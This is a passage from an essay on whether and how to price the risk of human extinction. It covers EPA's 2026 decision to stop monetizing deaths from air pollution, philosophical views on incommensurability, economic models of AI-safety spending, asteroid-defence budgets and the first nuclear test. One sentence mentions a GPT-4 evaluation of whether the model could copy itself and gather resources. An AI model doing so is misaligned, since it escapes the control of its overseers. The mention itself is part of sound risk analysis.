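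This supports the economists' claim that a calculation needs a price, but it does little to show what the price should be. The infinite result also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of falling below a fraction of today's consumption were 1% of the cube of that fraction, the promised dollar would be worth three cents without any floor. The model would still not be able to handle extinction itself, because the curve −1/c gives zero consumption a utility of minus infinity, and any positive probability of it brings back the doctor's problem.

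### An upper limit on the price

Survival cannot have absolute priority in practice. Anyone who tries to give it that priority must let differences in extinction risk of 1 in 10³⁰ decide everything, ignore risks that eventually add up to near-certain extinction, or lose the ability to tell small risks from large ones. Even philosophers who sympathise with absolute priorities allow some trade-offs. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, holds that no number of mild headaches outweighs a life, but accepts that people may drive to a shop for popcorn, even though enough such trips will eventually kill someone.

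The price could still be enormous. Suppose someone knowingly accepts a 10⁻³⁰ risk of extinction by crossing the street for £5. If the price rises in proportion to the risk, they value avoiding a 1% risk at no more than £5 × 10²⁸, which is over 500 trillion years of world output. A person with a price just below that limit would cross the street but refuse every gamble on AI that Jones or Bostrom considers. The everyday examples show that a price exists, but they don't support any of the risk cutoffs in the economists' tables.

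A person can also reject absolute priority for survival without having an exact rate at which they would trade extinction risk for other benefits. The continuity axiom requires a single probability at which the gamble and the status quo are equally good. But a real person might accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction for a cure for cancer, refuse a risk of 1 in 100, and have no settled view about most of the risks in between.

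A large risk may also have no price in money. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate the view that no number of headaches outweighs a life. One way is to cap the total value of the lesser good. Jones's utility curve with γ = 2 caps the value of consumption in the same way. In the earlier example, no income justified a risk above about 17%, though a doubled income justified one of up to 9%. Someone can therefore truthfully say that no amount of money is worth the end of humanity and still put a price on small risks of it.

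Having a price also does not entitle anyone to act on it. The five steps describe how a chooser ranks options, and they would be equally valid for someone who cared about nobody else. Whether an AI company may act on its own ranking when eight billion other people share the danger depends on those people's rights, which the continuity axiom does not address.

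## The US decision to stop pricing deaths from air pollution: incommensurable values and implicit prices

The argument from everyday risks depends on the assumptions that people who choose between two options have ranked them, and that ranking lives against money implies a price. Safety regulation is a good test of these assumptions because agencies have to make such choices and publish their reasons. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths avoided by reducing two kinds of air pollution. Economists have long warned that an agency that refuses to set a price will still use an implicit one, which will often be zero.

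### What the agency changed

EPA made the change in a rule limiting the nitrogen oxides that new gas turbines may emit. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), which cause heart and lung disease and early death. For decades EPA had estimated how many deaths a rule would prevent and multiplied that number by the value of a statistical life (VSL). In the new rule, EPA wrote that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" until it had more confidence in its models. It cited uncertainty rather than a moral objection to pricing lives, and argued that earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision".

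EPA still estimated industry's costs in dollars. In the economic analysis published with the rule, EPA (2026) put the cost of complying up to 2032 at $19.4 million and the savings from a looser limit on some efficient turbines at $53 million to $106 million, for a net saving of $34 million to $87 million. The agency reported the harm to health only as tons of nitrogen oxides and a description of the illnesses, with no number of deaths. The 2024 draft of the rule came with an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The draft was also much stricter, and EPA expected it to cut emissions by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, compared with 15 to 296 tons under the final rule.

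The agency reasonably objects to one of its old shortcuts, an average value per ton that ignored where the pollution went and how many people breathed it. But its cost estimates are uncertain too. It had no data on what better burners would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and noted that the result was probably too high. It gave no dollar value for deaths, not even an approximate one, though a wide range would have been more informative than no value. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, add that EPA's own software, built by a team Hubbell led, has long reported a range around each health estimate.

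W. Kip Viscusi helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks more than four decades ago. Newsday reported that he called valuing expected lives saved at zero "unprecedented". Brigit Hirsch, an EPA spokeswoman, replied that not monetizing the effect on health "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" it.

EPA has since extended the practice to its February 2026 repeal of tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal and oil plants. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) tabulates the savings in dollars, but Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency "did not quantify or monetize" the health effects of fine particles. On 16 March, six environmental and health groups asked a federal appeals court to review the turbine rule. The oil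 and gas industry also challenged it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

Outside economists have started estimating the dollar value of health effects, which EPA no longer does. In September, the agency repealed greenhouse gas limits for power plants, which also reduced other pollutants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, values the health benefits lost through that repeal at more than double what EPA estimates it will save. Resources for the Future expects this and other finished and proposed rollbacks, mainly of vehicle standards, to cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

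### Whether the price was zero

The published totals included the deaths at an implicit price of zero, since the net saving would have been the same whether the extra pollution killed nobody or a thousand people. Richard Revesz, an environmental law expert at New York University, told NPR in an interview carried by GBH that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base emission limits for new turbines on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, rather than on a comparison of that cost with priced health benefits. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that using a zero value for health to set the limits would have been unlawful, and that EPA did not do so. In one passage of the rule, EPA refused to relax a limit to 25 parts per million because the stricter limit probably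 cost about $8,000 per ton of nitrogen oxides, which it considered reasonable. Requiring that spending implies that EPA gave clean air some value.

For some large, efficient turbines, however, the rule allows 25 parts per million. EPA's figures imply that each of these turbines emits about 117 tons a year more than a cleaner but less efficient one. It also saves its owner about $1.3 million a year, after subtracting its higher purchase price spread over 30 years at 3% interest, or about $11,000 for each extra ton. An economist could therefore say that EPA's implicit price for a ton of nitrogen oxides is between $8,000 and $11,000, since the agency required spending $8,000 to avoid a ton but did not require giving up $11,000 to do so.

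Turning this into a price per death requires the number of deaths per ton. To illustrate with invented death rates, if 1,000 tons cause one death, the implicit price of preventing a death is $8 million to $11 million, close to the usual VSL. If it takes 10,000 tons, the price is ten times as high. EPA did not publish a number of deaths, so readers cannot work out the implicit price from the rule.

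### The case for an open price

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for pricing small risks in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that people will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but will hardly notice if lower taxes make hospitals slightly worse and a few more patients die. He proposed asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death.

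Without a set dollar value for preventing a death, governments may pay very different amounts for the same protection. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compares 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
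|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |

A typical control on toxic substances costs $2.8 million for each year of life it saves. The same money would save about 147 years of life through typical medical care. Even someone who thinks that life and money have no common measure has reason to prefer 147 years to one. This is the best argument for making implicit prices visible, and it holds even if no one had those prices in mind.

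But the table exaggerates how badly the government spent. The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling have pointed out that many of the expensive environmental measures were proposals the government never adopted. Rejecting a measure that costs $10 billion per year of life saved shows only that the government would not pay that much. The study also counts only deaths, so it leaves out much of what controls on toxic substances are for, such as preventing illness and protecting wildlife.

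### Goods that people value in different ways

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We use a hammer, admire a painting, love a child and respect a stranger. A price suits things we merely use, because we lose nothing by swapping one for another of equal worth. Pricing a person's safety treats it as exchangeable in the same way, which in Anderson's view fails to respect the person, however high the price.

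Anderson also doubts that wages show what workers think their lives are worth. A miner may take a dangerous job because it is the only way to support a family, without thinking the extra pay makes up for the danger. The same miner might well vote for a law requiring safer mines.

Joseph Raz explains in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) why refusing to trade something need not mean putting a very high price on it. Someone who would sell a friendship for money is not much of a friend, because refusing such offers is part of what friendship is. This does not mean that friendship is worth more than money. Raz thinks the two are incomparable, or in his word "incommensurable", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Most people would resent a stranger's offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, yet many would take a job that kept them away for as long.

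A commitment to humanity's survival could work the same way. Suppose one government let a billionaire buy the right to impose a small extinction risk for fun, and another approved vaccine research that carried the same risk and brought benefits worth the same amount. An economist would calculate the same implicit price for both, although only the first government had accepted money for putting humanity at risk. But the second government couldn't work out from Raz's account how much risk it may accept. A month away is compatible with a good marriage and 20 years probably isn't, but the idea of commitment doesn't determine where the limit lies between them. AI developers can also describe the benefits of their work as cures instead of money, so few of them would think that an objection to trading survival for money applies to them.

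### Neither better, worse nor equal

A person can find two options hard to rank without thinking it wrong to compare them. Suppose a regulator must choose between a strict limit that prevents ten deaths and a loose one that saves households $100 million, and judges after careful thought that neither is better. The two limits may still not be equally good. If the loose limit saved $101 million instead, it would clearly be better than before, so if it was exactly as good as the strict limit at $100 million, it must now be better than the strict limit. But the regulator may still think that neither is better, in which case the original options were not equally good.

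Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A loose limit that saves households only $1 in total is obviously worse than preventing ten deaths, so those two options are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that adding one more dollar of savings could make comparable options incomparable, so she concludes that they are still comparable at $100 million. This kind of reasoning is risky because it could also be used to show that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand. John Broome prefers to say that in such cases it is vague which option is better.

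On either account, the price becomes a range instead of disappearing. One regulator's judgments might look like this:

| Savings from the loose limit | Savings per death | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | The strict limit is better |
| $100 million | $10 million | On a par |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | The loose limit is better |

The same is possible for extinction. People who would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk and refuse a 1-in-100 risk, but have no settled view about the risks in between, may regard accepting and refusing those risks as on a par. They would still refuse an AI with a 5% risk. If their unsettled range ran up to 20%, their values would not determine whether to accept that AI, and Jones's cutoff of 4.9% would be more precise than their own views.

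Parity also makes it possible to lose lives through a series of reasonable choices. The regulator could swap the strict limit for the $100 million, and later swap the $100 million for a limit that prevents nine deaths. Each swap may be between options on a par, but together they result in one more death and no gain. To avoid this, the regulator has to remember its earlier choices and stick to them. An official price is one way to do that, even if a somewhat higher or lower price would have been just as reasonable.

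### Ackerman and Heinzerling against Sunstein

Ackerman and Heinzerling criticize the pricing of lives in regulation in their book *Priceless* (2004). They call life priceless because they think money is the wrong measure of it, not because they think its value is infinite. They argue that cost-benefit analysis relies on inflated estimates of industry's costs, gives future deaths less weight by discounting them, and in practice treats whatever economists cannot price as worthless. They want officials to consider deaths, illnesses and costs side by side and make an overall judgment. EPA's new practice is far from this, because the agency removed dollar values only from the benefits and also left out the number of deaths.

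Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defends the use of prices in *Valuing Life* (2014) and other works. He accepts that life and money are different kinds of good, but points out that agencies price small reductions in risk, not lives. People weigh small risks against money whenever they decide whether to pay for a safer car. If a family would pay at most $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, a rule that costs them $1,000 for the same protection leaves them worse off by their own standards. A poor family might have spent the difference on something that protected them better.

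Sunstein's argument is strongest when the people who pay for protection are the ones who receive it. With air pollution, a power company's customers may save money while people hundreds of miles downwind get ill. Asking what the downwind families would pay for clean air assumes that they should pay for it. It also puts a lower value on their safety if they are poor, although US agencies avoid this by using the same value of a statistical life for everyone.

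When agencies can't estimate a benefit, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be to justify the costs. EPA could have done this for the efficient turbines. The looser limit is worth having only if an extra ton of nitrogen oxides does less than about $11,000 of harm, leaving aside the climate benefit of burning less fuel. Officials could have published that figure and explained why they thought the harm was smaller, without claiming to know its exact size.

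Someone deciding about AI could also use break-even analysis. The break-even risk is the risk cutoff, which is about 9% in the example of a doubled income. A person confident that the risk was well above 9% could refuse to take it without estimating it exactly, but the cutoff still depends on a judgment of how bad extinction would be.

### Broome on certain death

Sunstein's defence depends on the risks being small. In a 1978 article, *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome argued that relying on small risks only hides the difficulty. Economists often approve a project if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Suppose a project will kill exactly one of 100,000 people, and nobody knows which. Each would accept $100 for the 1 in 100,000 risk, so $10 million would compensate everyone. If the project is worth $20 million, it passes this test.

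Now suppose someone discovers the victim's name before work begins. That person will not agree to die for any finite sum, because money is no use to the dead. The project therefore fails, although it would kill the same number of people as before. The officials always knew that someone would die, and Broome thought not knowing who was a poor reason for putting a low price on the death.

The compensation test would then forbid almost every large construction project if followed strictly, since building a long tunnel or motorway is likely to kill somebody. Broome took this as a reason to reject the test. Economists such as Michael Jones-Lee replied that policy has to deal with risks as people face them, before anyone can know who will die. They argued that each person's risk is small and that nearly everyone is better off in a society that builds tunnels.

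A risk of extinction changes this dispute in two ways. If there is a 1% chance that everyone will die, officials already know who the victims would be, and most likely nobody will die. This removes the ignorance Broome objected to, about who will die, and leaves real uncertainty about whether anyone will. In this respect, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction is easier to defend than a tunnel project that will almost certainly kill a worker.

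But most of the AI risks under discussion are much larger than that. The next table uses the utility curve from the repeated-doublings example to show how much compensation people would require. The middle column extrapolates from the rate at which people would trade very small risks for income. The last column shows the rise in income that would leave a person's expected utility unchanged.

| Risk of death | Rise in income at the small-risk rate | Rise in income needed |
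|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 25% | 36% |
| 10% | 50% | 125% |
| 15% | 75% | 750% |
| 17% | 85% | No rise is enough |

Utility on this curve has a ceiling, so no amount of money can compensate someone for a 17% risk of death, just as Broome said no amount could compensate for certain death. For a 10% risk, applying the rate of compensation for small risks gives less than half of what is needed.

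The economists' reply also relies on risks being repeated. People who accept thousands of small risks for thousands of benefits will probably live to enjoy most of the benefits, and if a worker dies building a tunnel, the employer can compensate the family and make the next project safer. After extinction, there would be no family to compensate and no next project. The reply still works for risks so small that humanity could take them many times and expect to survive, but it does little to justify a single gamble with a 5% or 10% chance of extinction.

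### Valuation or arithmetic

Under American law, officials can weigh lives against costs without pricing them. The limits for turbines rest on a judgment that a cost per ton is reasonable, and in 1973 a federal appeals court held that such limits do not require a quantified cost-benefit analysis. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency also assesses health benefits without a dollar value in some of its rules on hazardous pollutants. Leaving out the number of deaths was a worse failure than leaving out their price, because officials cannot weigh deaths they have not counted. If EPA had set an estimate of the deaths beside its $87 million, readers could have judged the exchange for themselves.

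Whether an implicit price shows what someone values depends on why they made the choice. EPA estimated that its 2024 standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, at a cost of roughly $130,000 per death prevented. The agency now wants to abandon that standard. This implies that it values preventing a death at less than $130,000 only if it based the decision on weighing costs against deaths. EPA's stated reason is that the previous administration skipped steps that Congress required. If that is the real reason, EPA would have abandoned the standard at any cost per death, and the $130,000 figure doesn't show how much it values preventing one.

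An implicit price is evidence of how much people value something only if a different price would have changed their decision. EPA let the efficient turbines emit 25 parts per million because no burner on the market could guarantee less and it had ruled out requiring a catalyst, so the $11,000 a ton that their owners save was not its reason. Similarly, if a company released a powerful AI without estimating the risk of extinction, the implicit price would not be evidence of how much it valued survival, because it would have gone ahead whatever that price was. Economists are therefore wrong to treat past choices as a record of what people think survival is worth, though they are right that such choices can waste lives, as the comparison by Tengs and colleagues shows.

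Avoiding that waste does not always require a price in money. Suppose $1 billion could reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion if spent on one danger, or by one in a million if spent on another. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second, even if they think survival and money are incommensurable. Deciding how much to take from schools, hospitals and private incomes is harder. Governments have made that decision for asteroids, and astronomers know the risk well enough for an observer to calculate the implicit price.

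## Asteroid defence: what governments pay to avoid extinction

A price on extinction risk can justify spending on safety as well as accepting the risk. In the 2025 paper on AI spending, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. The Yale economist Judith Chevalier replied by calculating what governments pay for asteroid defence, and arrived at a price per life about a tenth of the one Jones uses.

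### From Covid to AI

Jones starts with the pandemic, when Americans gave up 4% of GDP, largely by limiting their own activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as Covid, so Jones suggests that comparable spending to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile. The usual value of a statistical life (VSL) supports a larger sum. It implies that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year for 20 years.

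The two arguments are less consistent than they seem. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in the pandemic is about $3,400 per person at today's incomes. If that removed Covid's 0.3% mortality risk, the implicit price was $1.1 million per life, a ninth of the usual value of a statistical life (VSL). In 2020 Jones and two colleagues calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths, seven times what they did give up. If 4% was too low, the pandemic is evidence that people spend less on safety than the VSL implies they should. Chevalier makes the same point about asteroids.

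### How well the money works

The $100,000 is for removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. Jones therefore adds a formula for the risk that remains after spending x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × exp(−αx).

Here δ0 is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and unlimited spending would halve that. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

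Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65% of them, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting as many future people as are now alive would raise the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

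The percentages look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the time the danger arrives, when a 40-year-old who had 40 years left will have 30. At that value, the cut is worth only $25,000. The error seems to come from mismatched units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' income, so it counts ten years of spending as one. With matching units, the baseline justifies no spending, since even the first dollar buys less than 50 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same formula, so the 65% is too high as well.

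This result depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured, so it doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so at $7.5 million per life it breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by 0.11 percentage points. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion "straightforward to justify". If that were the yearly budget for a decade, the required cut would be about 0.04 points. That seems achievable if early research on a neglected problem does far more good than Jones's curve allows, but whether it would is a guess, because nobody has done that research yet.

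The economist Joshua Gans thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. If he is right, the main drawback of reducing the risk would be the delay to AI's benefits, a delay that Jones's model of spending leaves out.

### A price from asteroids

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more in AI safety but doubts that we can infer how much it will pay from Covid or car safety. People who stay at home in a pandemic mainly protect themselves, and a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Asteroid defence also protects countries that don't pay for it, and the largest asteroids could threaten the whole species.

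The calculation starts with the yearly risk. An asteroid large enough to threaten the collapse of civilisation hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years. A "city-killer" hits about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of landing on the United States, which covers 2% of the Earth's surface. Together these give

1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. Chevalier guesses that DART and the rest of NASA's programme have halved the risk, a cut of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that comes to about 4,080 lives saved on average. The programme cost at most $3 billion, or about $735,000 per life saved, which Chevalier rounds to $750,000.

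Small changes in the assumptions move this figure a long way:

| Assumption changed | Price per American life |
|---|---|
| None | $735,000 |
| The halving lasts 50 years, at no extra cost | $147,000 |
| The programme removed a tenth of the risk instead of half | $3.7 million |
| City-killers left out | $1.2 million |
| City-killers left out, and a large asteroid kills a quarter of Americans | $4.9 million |
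| City-killers left out, and the risk of a large impact updated for asteroids already found | $21 million |

Chevalier counts each of these impacts as killing all 340 million Americans. City-killers make up about 41% of the counted risk, though each would destroy only a city. The larger asteroids might not kill everyone either. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses a NASA estimate that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across could kill a quarter of the world's population.

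The last row matters most because one impact in 700,000 years is a long-run average, which does not reflect what astronomers have found. According to the US National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), they have located about 95% of the asteroids over 1 km, and none of those is a current threat. Newberry reports that these searches lowered the estimated chance of an impact by an asteroid of 1 to 10 km in the next century from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. Most of the discoveries came before DART, so the DART-era programme could reduce only the remaining risk. If it halved that risk, it cost $21 million per life, well above the usual VSL.

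Hardly any of the money governments spent on asteroid defence bought protection from extinction in the strict sense. *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022) estimates a 3% to 30% chance that an asteroid about 100 km across will hit Earth in the next billion years. Even at the top of that range, eliminating the danger for ten years would save about one American life on average. Newer spending goes mainly towards finding asteroids more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region.

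### What a purchase can show

A low price per life may mean only that asteroid defence was a bargain, just as someone who buys a loaf for $3 might have been willing to pay $6. If Congress knew what it was getting, its spending implies that it valued an American life at $735,000 or more. Finding an upper limit requires a case where Congress turned protection down. The implicit price in EPA's turbine rule was bounded in the same way, between a cost the agency imposed and one it did not.

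Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming constant returns to scale, meaning that another $3 billion would have bought as much safety again. Congress's refusal to spend the extra money would then imply that it valued a life at no more than $735,000. Chevalier notes that returns may diminish, which would raise that figure. They very probably do, because the first successful deflection proved that the method can work, and engineers would learn much less from a second identical one.

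Congress has turned down, or at least delayed, some protection. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90% of asteroids of 140 metres or more by 2020, but at first it provided little money. By 2023 astronomers had found about 42%. Congress has since been more generous with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the rest. It gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A House bill for 2027 includes another $283.7 million (American Geophysical Union, 2026). In NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), planned spending on planetary defence falls from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. This is mostly because the telescope needs much less money by then, so the drop does not imply that the value of an American life falls too.

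### Why governments might spend so little

If the price really is about $750,000, one explanation Chevalier considers is that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths in it. Citing Tännsjö, Chevalier notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad at all. But ignoring future generations only brings the price down to the ordinary VSL. For the price to be a tenth of that, people would have to mind dying less if everyone else died too. Some might, since nobody would be left to grieve, but there is little sign of it in what people say. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA should not do it, though their answers didn't commit them to paying for it.

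People may also misjudge small probabilities. Few voters could tell whether a budget suits a risk of 1 in 700,000 or 1 in 7 million, so politicians feel little pressure to get it right. Chevalier expects this to be worse for AI, where experts disagree about the odds and have no equivalent of the record of past asteroid impacts. If this explains the low spending, then the spending is a mistake, and an economist who used it to price extinction risk would repeat that mistake in policy.

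Other countries also have a reason to let someone else pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects them all. The European Space Agency (ESA) spent about $398 million on the Hera spacecraft, which has now reached the pair of asteroids DART visited (ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face*). By Chevalier's generous estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, in line with its lower incomes and VSL. The rest of the world spends almost nothing. Free-riding explains that pattern well. It explains the American budget less well, because Chevalier's calculation counts only the benefit to Americans, and self-interest alone should have led the US to spend more.

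Asteroid defence looks far cheaper per life saved when foreign lives are counted, as Newberry does. Newberry estimates that the worldwide search for large asteroids cost $600 million. Given a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding one on course to hit the Earth, a 1 in 20 chance that the warning would avert the disaster, and 1.9 billion lives at stake, the search cost about $31,600 per life saved.

A budget depends on how much people value the lives at risk, how likely they think the disaster is, and how much they expect the money to help, and one spending figure can't separate the three. A government that valued lives at $7.5 million, but expected a tenth of the benefit that Chevalier assumes, would have spent the same $3 billion. Asteroid budgets are therefore poor evidence of what avoiding extinction is worth, though they are better evidence of what governments will do. Chevalier is right to warn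 that the sums Jones contemplates need far more political will than anyone has shown over asteroids.

### When a price recommends caution

Governments could spend much more on preventing catastrophes without adopting any new view of extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to roads and pollution. They draw on published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to put an average American's risk of dying in such a disaster over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

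They propose a ten-year package costing less than $400 billion. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume it would cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even at a low VSL of $7 million, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

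Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points for the reduction in risk is a judgment. They defend it by saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. The package would still break even at about 0.06 points. Their argument on pandemics is firmer. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If such a pandemic comes once a century, making it a fifth less likely is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures they recommend would cost.

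A government that valued each life at Chevalier's figure of $750,000 would reject the package, which costs $2.2 million per American life saved even before discounting. Basing the price on past budgets would therefore continue the neglect that Shulman and Thornley want to correct, which would end if governments used the price that agencies apply to other deaths.

Jones's planner accepts some risk for the sake of growth, but by the same value of a statistical life (VSL), governments should pay to reduce risks they now largely ignore. This is a problem for critics who assume that pricing extinction is a way of excusing it. Refusing to use a price would leave the risks in place and remove one of the best arguments for paying to reduce them.

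Shulman and Thornley reject a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, because it would demand sacrifices that voters would never accept. They would instead count what citizens are willing to pay for humanity's future. If Americans would each give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save almost none of the people now alive, so counting only their deaths would justify almost no spending on it. The $5 would be what each person pays for humanity's survival itself, separate from what they would pay to prevent deaths.

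## The first nuclear test and particle colliders: a ceiling on risk instead of a price

If extinction risk has a price, a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. A ceiling is the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, and it stays the same however large a project's benefits are. Physicists had reason to want a ceiling before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, and again from 1999, when new particle colliders raised fears that an experiment could destroy the Earth.

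### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Some physicists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough, the reaction would spread around the world.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data they exaggerated the danger, for instance assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed in extremely hot air, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat air that much, according to the passages quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear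 Weapon*.

The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wrote in their last sentence that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström finds this eerily similar to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and called for further research. Both projects went ahead. But the physicists' report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so its last sentence isn't evidence of what the people who approved the test had read.

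The famous number appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, for a magazine. Compton had decided to proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Buck reported that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Later accounts disagree about the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal.

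In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any calculation could have produced such a figure. He considers Hans Bethe, who was central to the wartime work, the best witness. Bethe replied through a colleague that the analysis allows no meaningful statement about probabilities, and that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Bethe had been less absolute soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Compton apparently never corrected the interview, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity, so Kent infers that Compton did say it and did think three in a million was about the most that anyone should accept.

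Compton could have sincerely believed in this ceiling in 1959 even if he hadn't used it in 1945. If the physicists thought ignition was impossible, any ceiling above zero would have allowed the test.

If Compton did use a ceiling of three in a million, it would have stayed the same even as the expected benefit of the bomb fell. The project's leaders pressed ahead because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. With less to gain, someone using a price would have accepted less risk.

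### What the collider reviews offered

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The disaster that worried people most involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in particles called strange quarks. A dangerous strangelet would turn the ordinary matter around it into strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth.

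In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for a strange-matter disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny pieces of it would have to last long enough, a collision would have to be able to make such a piece, and the piece would have to be negatively charged. They consider each condition unlikely and conclude that established physics rules out the disaster.

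They also point out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This record gives an upper bound on the risk from the collider, but the bound depends on assumptions. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at high speed and might break up, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore used stars instead. Strangelets made in space would drift into newly forming stars and eventually blow them up, and astronomers see few such explosions.

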